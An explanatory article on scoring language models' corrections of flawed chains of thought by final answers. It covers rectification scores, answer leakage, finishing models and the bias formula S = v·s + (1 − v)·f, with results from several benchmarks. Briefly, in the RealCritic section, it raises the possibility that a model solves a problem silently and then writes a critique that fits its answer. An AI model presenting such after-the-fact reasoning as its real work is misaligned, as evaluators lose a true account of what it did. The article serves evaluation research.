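# Scoring a model's correction of flawed reasoning by the final answer it leads to

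## What it means to score a corrected chain of reasoning

A large language model, a program that generates text, usually writes out intermediate steps before it answers a mathematics problem. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought. To test whether models can fix faulty reasoning, researchers give a model a worked solution that contains an error and ask for a corrected one. Reading the corrected solutions line by line takes time and skill, so evaluators mostly check whether the final answer is right. This check is quick and easy to automate, but it can mislead, because a bad correction can reach the right answer and an evaluator can mark a good correction wrong.

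Writing out steps improves a model's results. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, note that a written rationale lets a model adapt the amount of computation to each part of a problem. But writing out steps also carries errors forward, because the model produces each step from text that includes the earlier ones. A wrong number on the second line tends to turn up again on the fifth.

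An error in a chain does not always carry through to the final answer. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, print a chain that sorts the words hypochlorite, ponderosa, phone and credulity into alphabetical order. The fourth step drops "hypochlorite", but the fifth gives all four words in the correct order. A chain is text that accompanies an answer, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) cautions that it is not a faithful record of the computation behind that answer.

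### The correction task

*Exposing the Achilles' Heel* (Singh, Nambi and Vineet, 2025) illustrates the task with a geometry problem, finding the product of the coordinates of the midpoint of the segment from (1, 1) to (−7, 5). The solution it supplies correctly states that the midpoint (h, k) is the average of the two endpoints and puts in the right numbers, but computes h = (1 + (−7))/2 as 6 instead of −3. It then correctly computes k = (1 + 5)/2 = 3 and ends at 6 × 3 = 18, while the right answer is −9.

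The *flawed chain* is the solution containing the error, and the *corrected chain* is the revised solution. The *corrector* is the model being tested on its ability to correct. Singh and colleagues prompt the corrector to judge the flawed chain, correct it if needed, and give a final answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, replied that the chain was wrong, rewrote it with h = −6/2 = −3, and answered −9. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that the chain was correct and answered 18.

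Other designs separate correcting from answering. The evaluator gives the corrected chain to a *finishing model*, which derives a final answer from it. The finishing model may be the corrector again or a second, often stronger, model. The evaluator then compares the final answer with the *reference answer*, the one the benchmark treats as correct. The last line of GPT-4o's corrected chain already contains −9, so a finishing model could copy the number without using any of the steps, a problem called *answer leakage*.

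Errors can get into the flawed chain in several ways, and what a correction shows depends on how they got there. The simplest way is to insert them by rule. To build their dataset MWP-MISTAKE, Singh and colleagues took correct solutions to word problems and swapped numbers or operators, replaced numbers with random ones, inserted an unrelated step, reordered the steps or deleted one. They concede that reordering and deletion introduce no explicit error, so it is unclear what a corrector would have to fix in those cases.

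A weaker model can supply the errors instead of a rule. Singh and colleagues also had small models solve the problems, kept the solutions with wrong final answers, and asked five volunteers to confirm that the reasoning contained a mistake. These mistakes affect several steps, whereas a rule usually changes only one.

A model may also be asked to correct its own flawed reasoning. This case matters most for a model working unsupervised, and it seems to be harder. *The Self-Correction Illusion* describes work by Tsui (2025) on a "self-correction blind spot", a gap between how models treat their own errors and how they treat errors from elsewhere. Scores on self-made errors are also hard to compare across models, because each model corrects a different set of errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarises a finding by Li (2026) that weaker models fix their own errors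 at a higher rate than stronger models, whose errors are deeper.

### Found, repaired and sound

A high score on the correction task could mean that the corrector noticed the error, that it fixed the error, or that it produced an error-free solution. Here, a chain is *repaired* if the original error is gone, whatever else the chain contains, and *sound* if all its steps are valid and support its conclusion. The midpoint problem is small enough to show how these outcomes can differ. In the table, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the reply that ends at 18, GPT-4o wrote the one that reaches −9 through a sound chain, and the other three replies are hypothetical.

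| What the corrector returns | Error found | Repaired | Sound | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the chain: h = 6, k = 3 | no | no | no | 18 |
| Rejects the value of h, writes h = 3, k = 3 | yes | no | no | 9 |
| Writes h = −3, k = 3, then −3 × 3 = 9 | yes | yes | no | 9 |
| Rejects the value of h, writes h = 3, k = −3 | yes | no | no | −9 |
| Writes h = −3, k = 3, then −3 × 3 = −9 | yes | yes | yes | −9 |

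Someone who sees only the final answer can't distinguish between the two replies that end at 9, even though one of them fixed the original error and made another mistake later. The same is true of the two replies that end at −9, one of which reaches that answer through two wrong signs.

Even "the error" can be ambiguous, because a single line can contain two mistakes. The flawed line turns −6/2 into 6, which drops the minus sign and skips the division. A corrector that divides but leaves out the minus sign has found the right line but fixed only one of the mistakes.

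Finding an error can also mean either recognizing that the chain is wrong somewhere or, more demandingly, naming the faulty step. Tyen and colleagues test the more demanding version by asking models for the number of the first step that contains a mistake. Li likewise splits self-correction into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. Detection and location are fairly easy to score once someone has labelled the flawed chains, because each chain needs only one label, which can be reused for every model tested.

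Repair and soundness are properties of newly written text, which differs with every corrector and every run. A valid correction of the midpoint solution could average the coordinates, as GPT-4o did, or start from 1 and move half the distance to −7, giving 1 − 4 = −3. It could also multiply the sums first and divide once, (−6 × 6)/4 = −9, in which case h never appears and no corrected line corresponds to the faulty one. A benchmark may include a reference solution, but a corrected chain can differ from it and still be valid.

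Somebody therefore has to read the steps, and for harder material the reader needs to know the subject. Tyen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing tasks, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, in which spotting a mistake requires no expertise. They still used at least three annotators for each chain that people labelled. Their annotators could stop at the first wrong step, but confirming that a chain is sound requires reading to the end. Annotators also sometimes disagree. An evaluator can instead use a *judge*, a model that assesses the steps rather than solving the problem, but then someone has to check the judge's reliability.

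Checking −9 takes none of this. A program extracts the last number and compares it with the reference answer. The share of corrected chains from which the reference answer is reached is the *answer score*, S. What evaluators would often like to know is the *soundness rate*, v, the share of corrected chains that are sound. Two further rates connect them. *Sensitivity*, s, is the share of sound corrected chains that lead to the reference answer, and the *false-positive rate*, f, is the share of unsound ones that lead to it anyway. By simple counting,

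S = v·s + (1 − v)·f.

Suppose that 60 of 100 corrected chains are sound and 57 of those lead to the reference answer, while 12 of the 40 unsound ones also do. Then S is 69% although v is 60%. The false-positive rate is 12 out of 40, or 30%. The *false discovery rate*, which is the share of right answers that come with an unsound chain, is 12 out of 69, or about 17%. Many papers call this second rate the false-positive rate, so it helps to check which denominator they use.

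### The dispute over self-correction

Much of the work on correction grew out of a dispute about whether models can fix their own reasoning without outside help. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) named this intrinsic self-correction. Some earlier papers had reported gains, but they had used the reference answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model could not spoil an answer that was already right. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without it, accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round of revision and 89.0% after two. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) reported a steeper fall on graph colouring, which requires colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match. GPT-4 solved 16 of 100 problems at the first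 attempt, one when it criticised its own attempts, and about 40 when a correct external checker criticised them. Fifteen separate guesses, with the checker picking out any correct one, also reached 40, which suggests that extra attempts explain most of the gain. Tyen and colleagues found that models were weak at finding errors. The best of their five models located the first mistake, or correctly reported none, in 52.87% of chains, yet results improved across all five tasks once the researchers told a model where the mistake was. The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues) concluded that no earlier work had shown successful self-correction from a prompted model's own feedback, except on tasks unusually suited to it. It found that reliable external feedback and large-scale fine-tuning did help.

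Later results are more favourable to self-correction but vary widely. Silver and colleagues planted errors in half-finished solutions and let each model continue. On GSM8K, the reasoning model R1 still got 89.3% right, compared with 96.4% without the planted errors, while Gemma 2 27B dropped from 90.8% to 12.1%. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, October 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares eleven correction methods on commonsense questions, mathematics and code. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own output, raised accuracy from 75.12% to 81.77% on the MATH problems and from 18.56% to 40.69% on GPQA, a hard science test. GPQA questions normally come with four options, so the starting accuracy is below what guessing would give, and part of the gain may have little to do with reasoning. Another method, Reflexion,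 lowered GSM8K accuracy from 86.46% to 67.64% when it ran without its external tools. DeepSeek-V3, which the benchmark classes as a reasoning model, stayed close to its baseline on most tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found gains on every benchmark when pooling five models, with large and consistent gains on logical satisfiability problems, where a model can easily check a proposed answer. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) studied 29 open-weight models and found that revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on the reading test BoolQ and in 10 of 28 on GSM8K.

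Almost all of this evidence, on both sides, rests on final answers. Silver and colleagues had a model grade the finished solutions against the known ones, and Zhang compared extracted answers with the benchmark's labels. CorrectBench relies mainly on answers and, for code, on whether programs pass their tests. Tyen and colleagues labeled individual steps, but only in the chains before correction. Kamoi and colleagues recommended that researchers examine the quality of the feedback as well as its results.

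These experiments also differ from a test built only from flawed chains. Zhang sent both right and wrong answers back for revision, so the change in accuracy reflects the number of answers recovered minus the number spoiled. When Llama-3.1-8B revised its GSM8K answers, 381 wrong ones became right and 44 right ones became wrong, a net gain of 25.5 percentage points. A test that supplies only flawed chains has no right answers to spoil, so its nearest equivalent is the recovery rate, which here is 381 of the 1,089 initially wrong answers, or 35%. The extracted integers don't show how many of those 381 had sound reasoning behind them.

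## Scoring by the corrector's own final answer

In most tests of correction, the corrector supplies the final answer in the same reply as the corrected chain. The evaluator counts the correction as successful if that answer matches the reference answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, used a simple version of this design. They had GPT-4 write 1,800 flawed chains, each with one error of a known type, such as a miscalculation, a wrong formula or a missing step. Each corrector had to judge whether a chain contained an error and, if it did, return a corrected solution and answer. Its score was the number of right answers divided by the number of flawed chains, so the corrected steps did not affect it. On two sets of word problems, GSM8K and MathQA, GPT-4 scored 88.3% and 81.0%, while GPT-3.5 scored 16.9% and 14.1%.

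### From right answers to a repair rate

Singh and colleagues go further and treat right answers as evidence of repair. Their dataset, MWP-MISTAKE, draws on five sets of problems, ranging from primary-school arithmetic to an Indian engineering entrance exam. It contains 535 correct solutions and six altered versions of each, one for each rule described earlier. It also contains 1,216 flawed reasoning chains from three small models.

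Singh and colleagues set two tasks. The midpoint problem was an example of Task 1. In Task 2, the corrector judges the chain and answers without writing out a correction. From Task 1 they compute a *rectification score*, the share of chains flagged as wrong for which the model gives the right final answer. If a model flags 90 of 100 chains and gets the right answer on 45 of the 90, its score is 45/90, or 50%. They explicitly assume that if a model flags a mistake and then reaches the right answer, "it has successfully rectified the incorrect reasoning step".

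GPT-4o scored 0.78 overall, Claude 3 Opus 0.75, GPT-4 0.66 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.49. GPT-4o's score ranged from 0.98 on the GSM8K chains altered by rule to 0.42 on the entrance exam, JEEBench. These models all date from 2024 or earlier and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest, though they are still useful for testing the method.

Singh and colleagues also gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o 100 each of their own wrong solutions to MATH problems. GPT-4's rectification score was 70% on the small models' errors and 53% on its own, although it noticed both kinds about equally well. GPT-4o's score fell from 84% to about 26%. The researchers conclude that models have trouble fixing their own mistakes, but a simpler possible explanation is that the problems differ in difficulty. A model's own errors come from problems it has just failed to solve, while the small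 models' errors come from problems many of which GPT-4 could probably solve unaided. A corrector that ignored the flawed chain and started afresh would show the same kind of drop. GPT-4o's figures fit this explanation. It reached the right answer on 26.5% of all its own flawed chains and on 25.5% of the ones it had flagged, so noticing an error seems to have made no difference.

### Right answers without repairs

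The published figures test the assumption more directly. On the GSM8K set, which mixes correct and altered chains, GPT-4o reached the right answer 98% of the time, but its F1 score for detecting flawed chains was only 0.85. F1 combines the share of flagged chains that are really flawed with the share of flawed chains that the model flags. Some of the shortfall comes from false alarms, so the gap alone doesn't prove that GPT-4o reached right answers on chains whose errors it had missed.

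GPT-4's results are clearer. Its F1 on GSM8K was 0.85 or more when a rule had changed the numbers, but 0.38 for reordered steps, 0.54 for deleted steps and 0.33 for an unrelated step. Every chain in these last three groups was altered, so the share GPT-4 flagged in each group can't be higher than its F1. GPT-4 must therefore have accepted at least 160 of their 279 chains. Yet it reached the right answer on 96% of the 651 GSM8K chains, so fewer than 30 of its answers were wrong. In at least 130 cases, then, GPT-4 reached the right answer without reporting anything wrong.

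One of the published examples shows how easily a corrector can get the right answer without repairing the reasoning. Gerald needs $400 for baseball supplies, has eight months to earn it and charges $10 a chore. The correct solution ends with 50 / 10 = 5 chores a month. All six altered versions still contain "50 / 10 = 5", including one with random numbers that reads "76 tasks a month because 50 / 10 = 5", so a corrector can copy the 5 from any of them. If it flags the reordered version, returns the steps in the same jumbled order and answers 5, the rectification score still counts this as a repair. The same can happen with deleted or unrelated steps, so for half of the rules the final answer can't show whether the corrector dealt with the alteration.

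The score may credit a model for rewriting reasoning that was already correct. Its definition covers every chain the model flags, and Singh and colleagues report that models constantly flag correct chains. If GPT-4o wrongly rejects a correct solution, rewrites it and reaches the same answer, the rewrite counts as a success.

Task 2 provides another check, because the model writes no correction. GPT-4 still answered 99% of the GSM8K set correctly, compared with 96% when it wrote corrections, so it didn't need to write them to get the answers on these chains. Written corrections seemed to matter more elsewhere. GPT-4o's accuracy on small models' GSM8K errors was 84% with a written correction and 61% without. Singh and colleagues infer that GPT-4o struggles to fix errors unless prompted to. However, the Task 2 prompt asks for an answer "based on the provided solution", which could lead a model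 to follow the flawed chain even when it could otherwise answer correctly.

The corrector's final answer also depends on its skill at solving problems. On the JEEBench set, GPT-4o and o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, were about equally good at detecting flawed chains, with F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.80. But o1 reached the right answer 86% of the time and GPT-4o only 38%. o1 may have been better at repairing the steps, or just better at the mathematics. Telling which requires comparing these results with how often each model solves the same problems from scratch.

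GPT-4o often seems to have written a new solution instead of repairing the flawed one. In the MATH chains altered by rule, a corrector that only undid the alteration would reproduce the reference solution almost word for word. Singh and colleagues measured this overlap with METEOR, a score for how closely two texts match. Among corrections with right answers, GPT-4o's averaged 0.48 and GPT-4's averaged 0.76. GPT-4o's corrected chains were also nearly twice as long, at about 148 words against 79. A new solution can be sound, but it is weak evidence that the model found the error in the old one.

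A model may also recall the answer from memory. Singh and colleagues gave models the first half of a published solution and asked for the rest. GPT-4o's completions matched the original more closely when the prompt named the dataset, which suggests that it had seen some of the solutions in training. It might recall the answers to those problems regardless of what the flawed chain contained.

The corrections did improve the steps on average. The researchers also scored the GSM8K steps with ReasonEval, an automatic method that uses a language model to rate validity. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.57 before correction to 0.74 after, and all twelve models improved at least slightly. But an average improvement doesn't show that the model repaired the reasoning every time it flagged an error and then reached the right answer.

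### Dividing by the errors a model detects

A separate problem is that the denominator of each model's rectification score includes only the chains that model flagged, so a model can raise its score by flagging only the easy ones. The counts below are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chains supplied | 100 | 100 |
| Chains flagged as wrong | 90 | 40 |
| Right answers among flagged chains | 63 | 36 |
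| Right answers ÷ flagged chains | 70% | 90% |
| Right answers ÷ all flawed chains | 63% | 36% |

Suppose that Model B flags only the 40 easiest chains and gets 36 of them right. Model A flags the same 40 chains and gets the same 36 right, but it also flags 50 harder chains and gets 27 of those right. Model A's rectification score is 20 points lower than Model B's, even though it gets 27 more chains right.

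On the flawed MathQA chains that Li and colleagues supplied, GLM-4 flagged 80.8% and reached the right answer on 57.4% of all the chains. Gemini Pro flagged only 26.0% and reached the right answer on 20.0%. The rectification score is the share of flagged chains that end in a right answer. If every right answer followed a flag, as the prompt intended, Gemini Pro would score 77% and GLM-4 71%, even though Gemini Pro corrected only about a third as many chains.

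A similar distortion arises when each model corrects its own errors. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three models the same 500 word problems and asked each to correct its own wrong answers. DeepSeek's chat model corrected 5 of 30 errors (16.7%), GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of 168 (26.8%) and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 43 of 148 (29.1%). DeepSeek came last, although it had solved 94% of the problems at the first attempt. With only 30 errors, its true correction rate could plausibly lie between 6% and 35%, so the ranking is uncertain. When Li asked separately whether the solutions were wrong, Haiku recognised only 15 of its 148 errors, so at least 28 of its 43 successful corrections were to solutions it had not recognised as wrong.

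Dividing by all the chains in the test avoids the first distortion, and reporting the detection rate alongside shows where a low score comes from. Stav and colleagues took this approach with newer models that revised their own answers, reporting the shares of the whole test set that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. On the open-ended part of BBEH, a hard reasoning benchmark, DeepSeek V3.1 changed 14.1% of answers from wrong to right and 2.4% from right to wrong. For Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the shares were only 1.8% and 0.4%, but 80.9% of its first answers were already right, so it had far fewer to correct. Neither measure depends on whether the model announced an error.

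### Scoring a critique by the correction it leads to

A critique is harder to score than an answer, so some researchers have scored only its verdict. In *CRITICBENCH*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) collected about 3,800 model responses to questions from 15 datasets and asked other models to criticise and then correct them. They scored critiques by how well the verdicts separated right responses from wrong ones, and corrections by the percentage of all questions with a right answer after correction. A model that changed nothing would score 48.37%, the percentage of responses that were right at the start. GPT-4 reached 69.96% with worked examples in the prompt, but 11 of the 15 models scored below 48.37%. When Lin and colleagues restricted GPT-4's corrections to the wrong responses, its score rose to 74.80%.

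A critique can reach the right verdict for bad reasons. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had a Qwen model criticise solutions to 100 MATH problems from CriticBench, and graduate students in scientific and technical subjects judged the critiques. The verdict was right in 81.3% of the critiques, but 26.0% of all critiques had the right verdict and were still poor, for example because they located the error in the wrong step. Nearly a third of the critiques that verdict matching would accept were therefore poor.

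Tang and colleagues replaced the verdict with the answer that the critic reaches after correcting the solution. In slightly simplified notation, their measure is

performance = E[1(y_correction)], where (y_critique, y_correction) ∼ P(x, s₀, prompt).

Here x is a question, s₀ is the solution under review, and P is the critic, which produces a critique and a correction together. The function 1(·) equals 1 if the correction ends at the right answer and 0 otherwise, and E averages over questions. The rationale is that a good critique should lead to a better solution. But y_critique doesn't appear inside the brackets of 1(·), so a useless critique followed by a right answer still scores 1. The student judges showed how often verdict matching goes wrong, but Tang and colleagues report no comparable check on critiques that led to right answers.

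The researchers recognised that a model might skip the critique and solve the problem afresh. They prompted the critic to go through the solution step by step, stop at the first error, copy the steps before it and continue from a corrected version of the faulty step. They also wrote a prompt for a judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to catch critics that solved the problem before criticising the solution, or that found an error but then worked around it with a new solution. Human annotators reviewed 100 critiques and found that 98% followed the rules, so the researchers left this check out of the regular scoring.

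That result is reassuring about the format, though a sample of 100 can't rule out a failure rate of several percent. It also covers only what the model writes down. A model could solve the problem without showing its work, compare its answer with the supplied one, and then write a critique that fits. This is especially concerning with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-mini, which work through a problem before writing their visible reply.

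RealCritic has 2,093 items from eight tasks, and about half of the supplied solutions reach the correct answer. Tang and colleagues deliberately took these from weaker models, whose working is often vague or wrong even when the answer is correct. In one example, a small model is asked how many digits follow the decimal point in 1/2¹⁰. It proposes to multiply "the base by the number of digits in the base", which makes no sense, and gives the correct answer, 10. A critic scores a point if it accepts this solution unchanged, but scores nothing if it rewrites the faulty working and then gets the wrong answer through an arithmetic mistake.

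The benchmark tests critics on their own solutions (self-critique) and on solutions from other models (cross-critique). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the eight tasks. In cross-critique, a critic that returned every solution unchanged would score about 50%.

| Model | Direct answer | After self-critique | After cross-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
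| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |

Only o1-mini improved on its own answers, by 3.3 points on average, while the other five models lost between 1.8 and 5.1. Tang and colleagues see this as a clear advantage for reasoning models. But o1-mini's gain depends on two tasks, College Math (up 24.0 points) and the science questions in ARC (up 19.4). Over the other six tasks it lost 2.9 points on average, much like the older models. Its direct score on College Math was only 20.1%, while every other model scored at least 40%. A score that low suggests that its first answers were badly formatted. If so, part of the "correction" may have been restating an answer in a form the grader could read.

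All six models lost accuracy when they criticised their own answers on the two multiple-choice tests, GPQA and MMLU-STEM. Qwen2.5-72B-Math fell from 86.3% to 50.7% on MMLU-STEM. The models may have rejected right answers because of their own critiques, but the critique prompt also introduces every question as a math problem, which may not suit multiple-choice science. The final answers don't show which explanation is correct.

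In cross-critique every model beat the 50% baseline on average, with the gains coming mostly from easier material. The models scored 35 to 44 points above the baseline on GSM8K, but all of them fell below it on GPQA. Tang and colleagues also ran three models on wrong solutions only, which removes the points for leaving a right answer alone. These three reached the right answer in 37.5% to 41.5% of cases overall, with at least 74% on GSM8K and under 20% on Minerva Math, a set of harder technical problems. This version comes closest to the answer score S for a test with only flawed chains.

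### Controlling the position and source of the error

Some experiments still score the final answer but control more of what happens before it. In one by Tyen and colleagues, the model does not have to find the error. Their dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, has 2,186 chains of reasoning by PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, each with a label for the first mistake. The researchers keep the steps before the mistake and discard the rest. The model writes the faulty step again with some randomness. Because it often repeats the same step, it gets up to eight attempts to produce a different one. It then finishes the chain as usual, without randomness.

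Among chains with wrong answers, restarting from the true location of the mistake recovered 43.9% on tracking shuffled objects, 23.5% on word sorting and 18.0% on multi-step arithmetic. Restarting from a random position recovered 20.4%, 11.8% and 10.6% on the same tasks. Knowing the true location clearly helps, but a good part of the gain comes from trying again.

This design gives more assurance about the steps than a free rewrite does, because the annotators had already found no mistake in the part it keeps. The new steps get no such check, and the replacement only has to differ from the original. This matters because a right answer can come with faulty reasoning. In the logical deduction task, 45 of the 300 original chains had right answers, but only 6 were labeled free of mistakes, so at least 39 of the right answers came with faulty reasoning.

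Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, varied the apparent source of the error. The same faulty working appears either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and the model continues from there. Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message).

A value of 0 means the placement makes no difference, and 1 means the model never recovers from the error in its own reply. The average was 64.5% across 14 models without special training in reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often reach the right answer when prompted to reconsider.

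The comparison has two strengths that MWP-MISTAKE lacks. Both conditions use the same problem and the same error, so problem difficulty can't explain the gap. For the GSM8K part, Tsui also used a second model to confirm that each planted error led to a wrong answer, which excludes harmless changes such as reordered steps. But accuracy here means reaching the right final answer, which a model can do by solving the whole problem again. That is easier when the error is in the user's message, because the model begins a new reply, than when the error is in its own reply and it has to interrupt itself. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of whose error it is from the effect of starting a new turn.

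The headline figure also depends on planted errors. When Tsui moved errors that models had made naturally into the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on how many of their own errors they could have caught, since they may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest or had it and failed to use it. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot on planted errors. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly reports that such models often answer correctly even when an injected error has corrupted their chain of thought.

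*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) also has models continue from an error, but it scores the next steps instead of the final answer. On tasks such as 4×4 Sudoku, it cuts each chain off immediately after the first error. The model gets credit for recognising the error if it declares a mistake in the next step, and for correcting it if it also gets the following step right. This works for Sudoku because the puzzle's rules determine whether a step is correct.

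## Scoring by a second model that derives the answer

Instead of taking the final answer from the corrector, an evaluator can use a second model as the finishing model.

One reason to have a second model derive the answer is that a correction may stop before reaching one. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps the opening steps of a solution while an automatic risk score stays low, and cuts off the rest. In one example, James has 30 fire, 20 grass and 40 water cards, loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards. The question asks for the percentage chance that he picks a water card. The solution correctly starts with 90 cards and counts 32 water cards after the loss, but then calculates the new total as 90 + 14 = 104, which ignores the 8 lost cards. The method keeps only the two correct steps, so there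 is no answer to check until a model continues from them. In this case, the model found a total of 96 and correctly answered 33%.

Using one finishing model also puts every answer in the same format, which avoids formatting problems like the one that may have lowered o1-mini's College Math score in the benchmark by Tang and colleagues. Correctors also make mistakes after repairing the reasoning correctly. If a strong model does the remaining arithmetic, a wrong answer is more likely to come from a fault in the chain of reasoning.

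### From corrected chain to score

The evaluator first removes any answer stated in the corrected chain, to prevent answer leakage. In the midpoint problem, this means deleting both the closing sentence that gives the answer as −9 and the line −3 × 3 = −9. That leaves h = −3 and k = 3, which the finishing model has to multiply. But deleting the multiplication also removes any mistake the corrector made in it, so the score no longer covers that step.

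Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, tested whether one model's chain of thought leads other models to the same answer. They had five open-weight models answer 100 medical calculation questions from each other's chains. To remove the answers from the chains, they told o4-mini, an OpenAI model, to delete every sentence that stated the answer and keep the rest word for word. Removing the answers mattered most for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Its accuracy on chains from GPT-OSS-20B fell from 39% to 26%. For the two largest models, with 32 billion parameters each, accuracy on the same chains went from 42% to 40% and from 39% to 44%, changes that could easily be noise. A weak finishing model seems to gain more from a leaked answer, probably because it is less able to work the answer out.

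The evaluator then decides whether to show the finishing model the original problem. A model that sees the problem can look up a number the chain leaves out, but it can also ignore the chain and solve the problem itself. Withholding the problem makes that much harder, but a sound chain may then fail because it mentions "the second endpoint" without giving the coordinates. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) withheld the problem in a related task, in which a model read a solution and a critique and reported which step the critique had rejected. Without the problem, the model had less chance to substitute its own judgement for the critique's.

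The instructions matter for the same reason. *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) includes a prompt that supplies a question and a chain of reasoning, with instructions to give the final answer followed by a check of the steps in at most 200 words. Because the answer comes first, a model that doesn't reason beforehand can't use the check to change it. Another prompt in the paper supplies evidence about where a chain went wrong, with instructions to correct the reasoning. That wording would be a poor choice for scoring a corrector, because it directs the finishing model to make the repairs. Even without such an instruction, a large reasoning budget gives the model room to rework unsound chains, though it also helps the model finish sound ones.

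The chain's position in the prompt can affect how the finishing model treats it. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) warns that a model may treat a flawed step in the user's message as a distractor or as part of the question. Its benchmark therefore places the step inside the model's own thinking, which is possible only with models that researchers run themselves. An evaluator who uses a closed commercial model as the finishing model may have to put the chain in the user's message.

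Pal and colleagues placed their chains inside the models' thinking, and the models often followed them closely. The five models scored between 14% and 43% on the medical questions with their own reasoning, but all five scored between 21% and 26% with chains from OpenThinker-7B, one of the weaker models. The stronger models could have scored higher by ignoring those chains, but they mostly followed them.

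Finally, the evaluator runs the finishing model, extracts its answer and compares it with the reference answer. The evaluator can run the model once without randomness and mark each chain right or wrong, or run it several times with randomness and give each chain a success rate. Using several runs reduces the effect of luck but takes more compute. The evaluator can also require an exact match or accept equivalent forms, such as 1/2 for 0.5. An exact match is simpler but rejects some right answers.

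### How common the design is

Few published benchmarks seem to have a stronger model finish the corrected chain. Most score the corrector's own answer, and a few use a judge. In *MagiC* (2025), for example, a model continues from flawed steps about an image, and a judge checks the continuation for the correction that human annotators wrote. The reasons above for using a stronger model are therefore mostly practical arguments, and there is little published experience to test them against.

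The closest published procedure is a filter for training data. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) have a model attempt a mathematics problem twice. If both attempts fail, they give the model one of its wrong solutions and the right answer, and it writes a corrected chain of reasoning. Because the model has seen the answer, it could invent steps to fit. They therefore remove the answer from the chain, give the problem and the remaining steps back to the same model, and keep the chain only if the model reaches the right answer.

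They describe this as a check that the reasoning "strictly entails" the answer. That is too strong, because the model also sees the problem and could fill a gap in the steps without mentioning it. This risk is reduced because the model has just failed the problem twice, but a stronger finishing model might solve it easily, which would make the check less strict. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 22.2% on five mathematics tests after training with this method, compared with 20.7% after training on solutions picked from sixteen attempts per problem. The comparison doesn't isolate the filter's contribution.

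### How the finishing model changes the score

As explained earlier, the answer score combines right answers from sound and unsound chains:

S = v·s + (1 − v)·f.

Rao and colleagues use the same formula with s = 1, which assumes that every correct solution passes. Subtracting v from both sides shows how far the answer score is from the soundness rate:

S − v = (1 − v)·f − v·(1 − s).

The term (1 − v)·f is the share of all corrected chains that are unsound but receive credit, and v·(1 − s) is the share that are sound but receive none. The table applies the formula to a strong and a weak finishing model, using invented rates.

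| | Strong finishing model | Weak finishing model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, s | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| False-positive rate, f | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Answer score when v = 0.40 | 0.812 | 0.41 |
| Bias when v = 0.40 | +0.412 | +0.01 |
| Answer score when v = 0.60 | 0.868 | 0.54 |
| Rise in the answer score | 0.056 | 0.13 |

The strong model almost never fails on a sound chain, but it also gets the right answer from 70% of the unsound ones, for instance by fixing the error itself. When 40% of the chains are sound, its answer score is 0.392 + 0.420 = 0.812, about twice the soundness rate. The weak model's score is 0.32 + 0.09 = 0.41, which is close to the soundness rate only because its failures on sound chains nearly cancel out its right answers from unsound ones. When 60% of the chains are sound, its score is 0.54, which is 0.06 too low.

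The strong model also compresses the differences between correctors. The formula can be rewritten as

S = f + v·(s − f),

so any change in v reaches the answer score multiplied by s − f. That factor is 0.28 for the strong model and 0.65 for the weak one. If a better corrector raises the soundness rate from 0.40 to 0.60, the answer score rises by 0.056 with the strong model and by 0.13 with the weak one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need about 670 chains per corrector with the strong model, but only about 230 with the weak one.

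If s and f are the same for every corrector and s is larger than f, compression doesn't change the ranking. But f can differ between correctors even when the finishing model is the same, because some errors are easier to recover from than others, and this difference can reverse the ranking. Suppose s is 0.95 for two correctors, A and B. Half of A's chains are sound and its false-positive rate is 0.3, so its answer score is 0.475 + 0.15 = 0.625. Only 40% of B's chains are sound, but its false-positive rate is 0.7, so its answer score is 0.38 + 0.42 = 0.80.

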